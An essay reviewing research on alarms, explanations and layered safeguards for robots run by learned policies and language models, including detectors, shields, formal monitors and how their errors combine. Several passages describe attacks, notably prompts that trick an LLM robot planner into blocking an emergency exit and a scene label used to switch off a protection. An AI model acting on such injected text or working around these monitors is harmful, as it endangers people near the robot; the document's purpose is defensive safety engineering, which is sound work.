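A warning can fail to help people even when it is usually right. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) asked drivers to spot hazards in short dashcam videos. When every video contained a hazard, a beep half a second beforehand made the drivers respond about 0.4 seconds sooner, even though 20% of the hazards came without a beep. In a second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard, and some of those had a beep too. The beeps then gave no measurable benefit, even in the group for whom 80% of the beeps signalled a real hazard. The hazards may have been too easy to spot for the beeps to help much, since drivers located them correctly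 93% of the time. A distracted driver, or someone who supervises a robot while doing other work, might benefit more.

### Why context helps

An explanation might help people quickly tell real alarms from false ones. Most research on robots instead starts with a real failure and tests whether an explanation helps people work out its cause.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, recruited people online to watch simulations of a robot failing to move an object from a table to a kitchen counter. Each failure had one of six causes, including a hidden object, an object out of reach and a navigation fault. Participants had to name the cause and choose a remedy. They judged six failures without help, then 12 more with one of four kinds of explanation or, in a control group, with none. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and all were correct.

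| Contents of the explanation | Example for a hidden object |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and context | The robot could not find the object because something hides it. |
| Last successful action and failed action | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object. |
| All three | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because something hides it. |

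The analysis covered 70 people, excluding 10 who had made no mistakes even without help. People were better at naming the cause when they got an explanation with context than when they got one without context or none at all. Explanations with context also helped them choose a remedy, compared with no explanation. Mentioning the last successful action helped too, and the explanation with all three parts worked best overall.

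Context helps because one failed action can have several causes that need different remedies. "The robot could not find the object" could mean that the object is hidden, so someone has to clear the view, or that it is missing, so someone has to fetch it. If the two causes are equally common and nothing in the scene distinguishes them, a person who knows only the failed action will choose the right remedy half the time. The explanation with all three parts also helped when the fault was inside the robot and not visible in the scene. This is encouraging for overseers that read a policy's activations, because they may be able to report causes that a bystander can't see.

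Das and colleagues then trained ten small networks to write such explanations from the robot's state, and tested the best one in a second study with 41 people. Its explanations helped people name the cause about as well as the handwritten ones did. For remedies, the improvement over no explanation fell just short of statistical significance. On average, the ten networks produced the correct explanation 82% of the time, so some of the explanations people saw were probably wrong. The researchers did not analyse any wrong explanations separately, so it is unclear whether they misled anyone.

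### When more detail helps

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested explanations on 55 people who had to help a real robot when it failed. Each person worked with the robot to fill a shelf over four rounds. When the robot couldn't pick up, carry or place an object, it asked aloud for help. A short request named only the failed action and asked the person to take over. A medium one added the cause. A full one also mentioned the last successful action and gave more precise instructions.

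In the first round, the benefit depended on the type of failure.

- Picking up: everyone who heard the short or the full request handed the object to the robot correctly, probably because the problem was obvious.
- Carrying: 82% succeeded after the short request, 55% after the medium one and 97% after the full one. The medium group was also the slowest.
- Placing: 18% succeeded after the short request and 61% after the full one. The object belonged on a lower shelf that the robot couldn't reach, and many people put it on the upper shelf.

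Khanna and colleagues suggest that a cause without a clear remedy can distract people. That may explain the result for carrying, but only 11 people heard the medium request, and the difference between 82% and 55% is three people.

Placing remained difficult in later rounds. The table combines the published results for rounds three and four, with 22 attempts in each row.

| Requests from the robot | Objects placed correctly |
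|---|---|
| Short in every round | 18% |
| Medium in every round | 41% |
| Full in every round | 73% |
| Full in the first round, then short | 50% |
| Less detail each round, with no words in the last | 32% |

People who heard only short requests didn't improve with practice, perhaps because they never learned that they were using the wrong shelf. One full request at the start seems to have helped some people later, although the samples are small. So an overseer could explain a new kind of alarm fully the first time and shorten the message when it recurs, if the same person is still in charge.

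The full request added both a more detailed explanation of the failure and an instruction about where the object should go. The instruction may account for much of the gain. If so, giving people a specific remedy helps more than explaining the cause better.

### Satisfaction, confidence and correct action

After the first round, people were about equally satisfied with the short, medium and full requests. They also took about the same time to deal with placing failures whichever request they heard. Measuring only satisfaction or time would therefore not have revealed the difference between 18% and 61%.

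People's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), 45 people judged similar failures. Explanations that named only the failed action made people about as confident as explanations with context, but led them to the right remedy less often. The confidence question covered only whether they knew which action had failed, and both kinds of explanation named it. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), people trusted a robot more and thought it more intelligent if it explained problems before they happened, but more trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it.

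Engineers should therefore evaluate an overseer's explanations by measuring whether people intervene when needed, leave the robot alone otherwise, and choose the right remedy. Satisfaction and speed are also worth recording, but they can't replace these measures.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain failures for which nobody has scripted an explanation, but researchers have seldom tested these explanations on people. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a language model that explains failures using information from the robot's own software. In tests, it correctly explained every time why the robot couldn't locate an object, and its suggested remedies were right 78% of the time. In an early trial, however, it inferred from a green apple in the scene that the robot had information on a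 "greenish mug". Another system, in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), usually produced readable comparisons of two robot plans, but one comparison was 941 words long. Neither paper includes a user study.

In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) did test people. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 24 requests for help on behalf of a robot, and 70 people tried to follow them in a browser game. The tasks included driving the robot, finding an object and connecting two of the robot's parts. Half of the people could see reference information, such as the names of the parts. They succeeded in 74% of attempts, compared with 58% for the others.

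Requests written by people had the same weakness, mostly when they relied on the parts' names. When the task was to connect parts, requests that used only names worked for 89% of people who could see labels and 7% of those who couldn't. Requests that described how the parts looked, without naming them, worked for 86% and 69%. The researchers did not assign the style of request at random, but the difference is easy to explain, because the names were invented and nobody could guess what they referred to. An overseer should likewise write "the finger nearest the handle" instead of "gripper joint 2".

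Among people who lacked the reference information, the language models' explanations did at least as well as those by human writers, although the results come from separate studies. But the models received the correct goal and the facts needed to explain it. An overseer has to infer what is wrong, sometimes from a translation with false details, and its message may sound just as clear when it is wrong.

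### What happens when the explanation is wrong

The best evidence comes from question answering. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional language model. Some answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation, links to sources or both. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, more confident, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. With alarms, the equivalent of accepting a wrong answer would be stopping a robot that is working properly because the overseer's explanation of a false alarm was convincing.

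Wrong explanations can also make people less willing to rely on a system that works correctly. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car always drove correctly, and only the accuracy of its explanations varied. On a scale from 1 to 10, people's average willingness to rely on the car was 3.65 when the explanations were accurate, 2.43 when they had small errors and 1.60 when they had large ones, according to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025). People also rated the driving as worse when the explanations were wrong, although it was identical.

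I think the two results differ mainly because the passengers could check the explanations more easily. They could see the road, so they noticed when an explanation didn't match it. The people answering questions didn't know the answers, so a wrong explanation looked much like a right one. A robot's overseer could run into both problems. If it raises a real alarm but misdescribes something the person can see, the person may dismiss the alarm. If it makes a false claim about the policy's internal state, such as "the policy has mistaken the rim for the handle", the person can't see the mistake and may believe it.

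### Making alarms cheaper to check

Supporters of explanations can reply that a good one makes errors easier to find, and the study by Kim and colleagues partly supports them. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with links to sources or when an explanation contradicted itself. The second result needs replication, because only three of the wrong explanations contained contradictions. Links help only people who use them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on any.

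A robot can attach a picture or short video to an alarm, much as a writer cites a source. Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, tested explanations that combined speech with a display of what the robot had detected. In some, the speech contradicted the display, as when the robot said it couldn't find the television while the display showed that it had detected one. People's ratings of how correct an explanation was depended on whether its parts agreed, and contradictions seemed to matter most. The analysis is preliminary and doesn't show what people would have done about the failure.

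In the example at the start, 1,000 runs produce 140 alarms. Checking them takes 2 hours and 20 minutes if a person has to watch a one-minute recording for each, but about 12 minutes if the person can judge each one from a picture in 5 seconds. Suppose the person confirms 90% of the real alarms this way and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 40 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so the share of real alarms rises from 32% to 81%. The person wrongly dismisses four or five real failures, in addition to the five that the overseer missed.

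This calculation assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the overseer's. Showing the person a picture may keep those errors unrelated, but showing more text from the same language model doesn't, because the same mistake can produce both the alarm and the explanation.

### What an alarm message should contain

These results suggest a message with four parts. For the cup of water, it might read:

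> The robot has paused. One finger may be inside the guest's cup (see picture). About one in three alarms like this is real. If the finger is in the water, take the cup and pour a fresh one. If not, press "continue". The system has not checked whether the cup is slipping.

The message starts with the evidence, described in words that match something the person can see. If the overseer relies on the policy's internal state and no camera shows the problem, the message should mention that, because the person can't check the claim by looking.

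The confidence figure should be the share of similar alarms that turned out to be real, rather than the anomaly score or the language model's own estimate. Engineers have to measure this share and update it when the policy's failure rate changes. Nobody has shown that a figure such as "one in three" would prevent the cry-wolf effect, but people can use it to see that an alarm deserves a quick check rather than automatic obedience.

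The options should be specific, since "place it for me" led most people to the wrong shelf. They should also cover false alarms, because the overseer's guess that there is a finger in the water could be wrong.

Listing the unchecked hazards matters because a message directs attention to one place. In a simulated search for cancers, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people reported more cancers that weren't there when a computer had marked the wrong spot than when it had marked nothing. It also found signs that they relied too heavily on the computer's marks. Someone who looks only for a finger in the water might similarly overlook a slipping cup. People will stop reading a long list, so engineers should limit it to serious hazards that the overseer often misses.

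A fair test of such messages would include false alarms with convincing explanations and real alarms with wrong explanations, at realistic rates. It would compare the full message with a plain beep and with a beep plus a picture. If the beep and picture worked as well as the full message, the language model's words would add little for the person who responds.

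## How can the four be combined?

A person who answers an alarm decides what the robot does next. If nobody can answer in time, engineers have to choose which overseer's output overrides the others'. Researchers have tested four arrangements, which differ in how much a language model's mistake can affect the robot's actions.

| Job of the language model | Final say over the action | Effect of a mistake |
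|---|---|---|
| Chooses the response to an alarm | The language model, among options that a controller keeps safe | The robot ignores a real danger, or breaks off for nothing |
| Writes a rule | A shield or filter that enforces the rule | The filter enforces the wrong rule exactly |
| Reports facts | A formal monitor with a fixed rule | The rule does not apply when it should, or the reverse |
| Explains an alarm | The detector, or a person | The person may misunderstand the alarm |

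### Buying time for a slow answer

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* describes AESOP, a system for drones and other fast robots. A fast detector flags an anomaly, and the controller keeps the robot safe until a slow language model responds.

1. Before use, engineers collect descriptions of ordinary scenes. A small language model turns each one into an embedding $e_i$.
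2. In flight, an object detector describes the current camera image, and the small model computes its embedding $e_t$. The anomaly score depends on the most similar stored scene:
$$s = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|}.$$
A perfect match scores $-1$, and the score rises as the best match gets worse. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores that ordinary scenes get when the system compares them with each other.
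3. The controller plans a route to the goal, along with routes to recovery sets. These are regions where the robot can stay safely, such as an alternative landing site.
4. After an alarm, a larger language model receives the description. It either dismisses the anomaly as harmless or names a recovery set. Engineers set $K$, the largest number of time steps this may take. All the recovery routes are identical for the first $K$ steps, so the robot can start along them before it knows which one it will need.
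5. When the answer arrives, the robot resumes its task or follows the chosen route.

The paper proves that the robot always stays within its physical safety limits and reaches the chosen recovery set in time. The proof assumes an accurate model of the robot's motion, at least one available recovery route at the start, and an answer within $K$ steps. The paper's detector compares descriptions of the scene, but one that uses the policy's activations could trigger the same process.

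In 500 simulated scenarios with an allowance of 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the region that the language model chose. It reached that region in 23% of cases with a planner that kept recovery routes open but did not account for the delay, and in 15% with one that started planning only after the alarm. On a real drone, detecting objects and computing the embedding took about 53 ms, while GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds to answer and GPT-4 took 18.9. Newer models may be faster, but $K$ has to cover the slowest answer, not the average one. The paper does not specify what the robot should do if an answer comes too late.

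The proof doesn't cover the language model's judgment. In a text-based test about an air taxi, GPT-4 ordered an intervention for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. It would therefore have cancelled the alarm for about one danger in nine. The language model also never reviews a danger that the fast detector misses. In simulated driving scenes, the best fast detector caught 95% of anomalies when it received correct lists of objects. If both figures applied to one robot and the errors were independent, the robot would respond to $0.95 \times 0.89$, or about 85%, of dangers.

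The stored scenes also need to cover the places where the robot works. A version that compared images directly had a false-alarm rate of 5% in the driving test, but the rate rose to 57% when the stored images came only from other routes. With that many false alarms, a robot would keep slowing down to wait for answers.

### Exact enforcement of a rule that may be wrong

A language model can write safety rules in advance for a faster system to enforce. For example, a robot arm carrying a cup of water over a laptop could ruin the laptop by spilling, even if the arm touches nothing. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write rules for such cases. Cameras produce a three-dimensional map of labelled objects. Software then asks GPT-4o whether holding the cup above, under or around each object would be unsafe, whether the arm should approach the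 object cautiously, and whether the arm may rotate the cup. If GPT-4o judges "above the laptop" unsafe, the software defines a shape that covers the laptop and all the space over it within the arm's reach. A control barrier function then keeps the gripper out of that shape. This filter runs 45 times a second, since it doesn't have to wait for GPT-4o.

In a test of this, a person steered the arm by remote control. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm was breaking a rule 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. It never broke a rule when GPT-4o's rules were in force.

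That result measures whether the rules were obeyed, not whether they were the right rules. GPT-4o found 99% of the just over 50 correct rules in a test set, but only 60% of the rules it wrote were correct. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until GPT-4o did well enough, so it may do worse on new scenes. An unnecessary rule usually causes a detour, while a missing one can allow an accident. The rule against tilting the cup is also weaker than the others. The filter penalises rotation instead of forbidding it, because a strict limit could leave the arm with no permitted command.

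Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, prove more about enforcement. Their system, RoboGuard, checks the plans that a language model writes for a mobile robot. Engineers supply three general rules, which tell the robot to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes a temporal-logic formula for each. The full specification requires all of them:

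$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}.$$

Software uses an automaton to check the plan the first model proposes, and replaces the plan if it breaks the specification. The final plan therefore always satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$.

The RoboGuard tests used prompts designed to trick the planner into harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit. The most effective attack worked in 92.3% of simulated trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2%. The robot still completed all the safe tasks. The second language model never receives the user's text, so a user can't argue with it directly. Since the enforcement is exact, the remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. To write a suitable formula, the model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer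 can be a weapon. When it had to write formulas without first reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because a rule about people has no effect if the map doesn't show the person.

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, let people add rules while a robot is driving. From an instruction such as "be quiet around the bed", a language model fills in a template with an object, a minimum distance and a maximum speed. The filter then keeps the following margin positive:

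$$l(x) = \min\big(l_{\text{language}}(x),\ l_{\text{collision}}(x)\big).$$

The margin is the minimum of several terms. An instruction adds a term, which can lower the margin but never raise it, so no instruction can cancel the rule against collisions. The filter has no formal guarantee because it checks only a sample of possible routes over a short period, although a slow robot can usually brake in time.

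Newer systems extend the idea to other settings. *LabGuard* (2026) compiles written laboratory rules into monitors. Given the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations", it produces a monitor that blocks any pouring, transfer or mixing that would combine sodium hypochlorite with hydrochloric acid. In a hardware test in *CSF* (2026), a person came into view after a robot had started to punch or kick an object. The updated list of what was in the scene activated a rule that protects people, and a control barrier filter redirected the rest of the movement before the strike.

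*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies a single learned filter that takes a constraint in words, so nobody has to write a formula. It found that adding a constraint to the policy's instructions can have little effect on the policy's actions, which is a good reason to use a separate filter. But a learned filter can misapply a correctly worded constraint, so this approach gives up exact enforcement.

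### Letting the language model report the facts

Engineers can also write the rule themselves and ask a language model when it applies. Suppose the rule is "once a finger has touched the water, do not offer the cup". A vision-language model looks at the picture and answers whether a finger is in the water, and a formal monitor uses those answers to check whether the rule has been followed.

*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (2024) uses a similar division of labour to search videos. A vision model detects propositions in each frame, such as "children" and "school-zone sign". Software builds an automaton with one state for each combination of true and false propositions. A model checker then tests whether the video satisfies a rule about those propositions.

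On a robot, false answers can do damage. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), a VLM decides from a camera image whether the robot has completed a subtask. A false "yes" ends the subtask too early, and later ones may then fail as well. The paper describes three ways to reduce this risk:

- The question concerns a state, such as "the cup is on the tray", rather than an action, such as "the robot puts down the cup".
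- The VLM checks only the final state before the robot drives to another place, not every step along the way.
- Signals from the arm and gripper trigger the question, so the system doesn't ask at regular intervals.

Asking fewer questions makes a false answer less likely. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being a false "yes", at least one occurs in 63% of runs with 100 questions, but in 5% of runs with five.

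*VoLo* (2026) shows how engineers can audit such answers. Its simulated tasks come with handwritten conditions for success and conditions that must hold throughout. Software checks the VLM's answers against these conditions and records when the VLM declares an unfinished task complete, overlooks a completed one or misses a failure that blocks progress. The audit found hundreds of errors, including mistakes in planning and tool use.

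When a proposition is a measured quantity, engineers can bound its error statistically. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* proves that the basic quantities need to be calibrated only once, even if the rule later changes. This works because "and" takes the lower of two margins and "or" takes the higher, so neither can magnify an error. If every basic margin is within 0.1 of its true value, so is the margin of any rule built from them with "and" and "or". A VLM that answers only "yes" or "no" provides no such margin.

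A false "no" can disable a rule without anyone deciding to disable it. Engineers can reduce this danger by requiring confirmation that an action is safe before the arm takes it. If the rule is "offer the cup only after confirming that no finger has touched the water", the arm waits when the answer is "unknown". It would still offer the cup after a confident wrong answer.

### Explaining alarms without the power to cancel them

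The most cautious arrangement, as in MIND, leaves the language model out of the decision. *Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) tested this arrangement on recordings of attacks on industrial plants. Its detector checks rules such as "an open valve should increase the flow" and looks for persistent violations. GPT-5-mini then receives a summary of the violations and writes an explanation that cites them by number, so an operator can check each claim.

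The detector caught 65.5% of attacks in one dataset and 60% in another. Adding the language model didn't change these rates, because the model had no way to affect detection. The experiment therefore confirms that the separation works, but not that the explanations help, since the researchers judged them only by reading them.

This arrangement keeps all of the detector's guarantees and weaknesses. The language model can't catch attacks that the detector misses, and in the second dataset an operator would still have had to deal with all 21 false alarms. GPT-5-mini usually reported lower confidence when the evidence was weak, which might help an operator decide which alarms to check first.

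### What happens when alarms are joined

If two overseers can each raise an alarm, the robot can stop when either does (an "or" rule) or only when both do (an "and" rule). *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured both options with two small networks that monitor robot policies from camera images. The detector estimates whether the current image looks like part of a failed run. The predictor estimates how the scene will look after the proposed action, then applies the detector's scoring layer to that estimate. The table shows the results for OpenVLA in 75 failed and 75 successful runs.

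| Alarm from | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45 | 14 |
| Predictor alone | 58 | 13 |
| Either | 62 | 21 |
| Both | 41 | 6 |

"Or" caught 21 more failures than "and", but raised 15 more false alarms. It also gives earlier warnings, because it doesn't have to wait for the slower detector. Liu and colleagues prefer "or", which did better in all four of their test settings on a score that rewards early detection and penalises false alarms. Römer and colleagues chose "and" for their own detector because "or" very often raised false alarms. The better choice depends on how many false alarms each detector raises alone.

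Sentinel raises an alarm if either its consistency score or its VLM indicates a failure. Agia and colleagues justify this simple rule by noting that weighting the two detectors by reliability may require recordings of failures, which they assume engineers don't have.

Both rules work less well when the overseers make the same mistakes. If they miss failures at rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the correlation between their misses is $\phi$, then

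$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \phi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

The detector missed 30 of the 75 failures and the predictor missed 17. They missed 13 of the same failures, compared with about 7 if their errors had been independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40. Shared errors also weakened the "and" combination, since the two networks raised 6 false alarms together, compared with the 2 or 3 expected from independent errors. The overlap is unsurprising because both networks use the same camera images and the same scoring layer. These counts come from one training run at one threshold, so another run could give a somewhat different correlation.

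A language model that reads a translation of the policy's activations may make the same errors as an anomaly detector on those activations. If the activations don't encode the finger in the water, neither can detect it. A distance sensor or a second camera would probably add more independent evidence than another monitor on the same activations.

### Adding restrictions and lifting them

A language model that may only add restrictions works like "or", because it can stop the robot on its own. A language model that may cancel alarms works like "and", because the robot stops only if the detector raises an alarm and the language model doesn't cancel it. AESOP lets its language model cancel alarms.

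Take the robot that fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, with a detector that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs. Suppose a language model also judges 90% of failures and 90% of successes correctly, and its errors are independent of the detector's. The table shows the expected results.

| Role of the language model | Failures caught | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 95 |
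| May only lift alarms | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| May only add alarms | 49.5 | 180.5 |

Letting the language model lift alarms avoids 85.5 needless stops but lets through 4.5 more failures. Letting it add alarms prevents 4.5 failures but causes 85.5 more needless stops. On these figures, adding alarms is worthwhile if a failure is more than 19 times as bad as a needless stop, and lifting them is worthwhile below that ratio. If the language model made exactly the same mistakes as the detector, all three rows would be the same.

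Let $S$ be the actions that the shield allows and $L$ those that the language model allows. If the language model can only add restrictions, the robot chooses from $S \cap L$. Every action in that set is also in $S$, so the shield's proof still holds however bad the language model's judgment is. If the language model can lift restrictions, the robot can take actions outside $S$, and the proof no longer applies. An attacker who controls a label in the scene could then make the model switch off a protection. If the model can only add restrictions, the attacker can at worst make it stop the robot.

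Adding restrictions can also cause problems, because the language model may forbid every action the shield allows. In the earlier example of an arm four cells from a person at speed 3, braking is the only safe action. If the language model forbids hard braking because the water might spill, $S \cap L$ is empty. The shield's choice must then take priority, even if the water spills.

*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) reports that language models also often tighten limits without justification when they revise safety rules, for example by changing $0 < x$ to $0 < x < 8$. Nothing in the description of the system's operating conditions supports the new upper limit, though it makes the rule look safer. The paper recommends checking new limits against that description, even when the model's explanation sounds convincing.

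I think the language model should be able to dismiss only alarms that mean "this is unusual", such as those from an anomaly detector. Harmless events trigger many of these alarms, and a robot that can't dismiss any of them may be useless. The language model should not be able to override a shield or an alarm about a violated rule.

### The guest's cup, from instruction to handover

A full design for the cup of water could work as follows.

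1. Before the arm enters service, engineers build a shield from the rule about speed and distance. It uses a dedicated distance sensor, and no other component can change it.
2. Someone tells the arm that the water is for a guest. The language model selects extra rules from templates that engineers have checked, such as keeping the fingers outside the rim and the cup away from the laptop. The arm hasn't moved yet, so a few seconds' delay does no harm. For a houseplant, the model would leave out the rule about fingers.
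3. As the arm moves, filters apply the rules to every command, and an anomaly detector checks the policy's activations.
4. If the activations look unusual, the arm slows down and follows a route that keeps a safe stopping place within reach. Putting the cup down may be better than stopping in mid-air, but *Physical AI* notes that this needs a suitable surface and a feasible way to approach it.
5. The language model receives the translation and a picture. If only the tablecloth is new, it may lift the alarm. If a finger may be inside the cup, or the answer is "unknown" or late, the arm puts the cup down and asks a person.
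6. Just before the arm offers the cup, the system asks about the finger again, even if no alarm has sounded. This matters because an anomaly detector trained on plenty of rim grasps would see nothing unusual.
7. If the answer is ever "yes", a formal monitor blocks the offer until a person confirms that the water is fresh. A later picture with no finger in it doesn't reset the monitor, because the water is still contaminated.

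A language model allowed to lift every restriction could undo most of this with one mistake, such as deciding that the guest is in a hurry. Allowing it only to add restrictions would prevent that, but the arm would have to call a person for every new tablecloth.

Nobody seems to have tested a complete design like this on a robot. Its weakest point is probably the camera. If steam hides the inside of the cup, the filter can't locate the finger, the picture doesn't show it, and the arm may not find a clear place to put the cup down. *Physical AI* warns that one shared failure can defeat several safeguards, and recommends testing them together as well as separately. For this arm, the tests should include handovers with a fogged lens.
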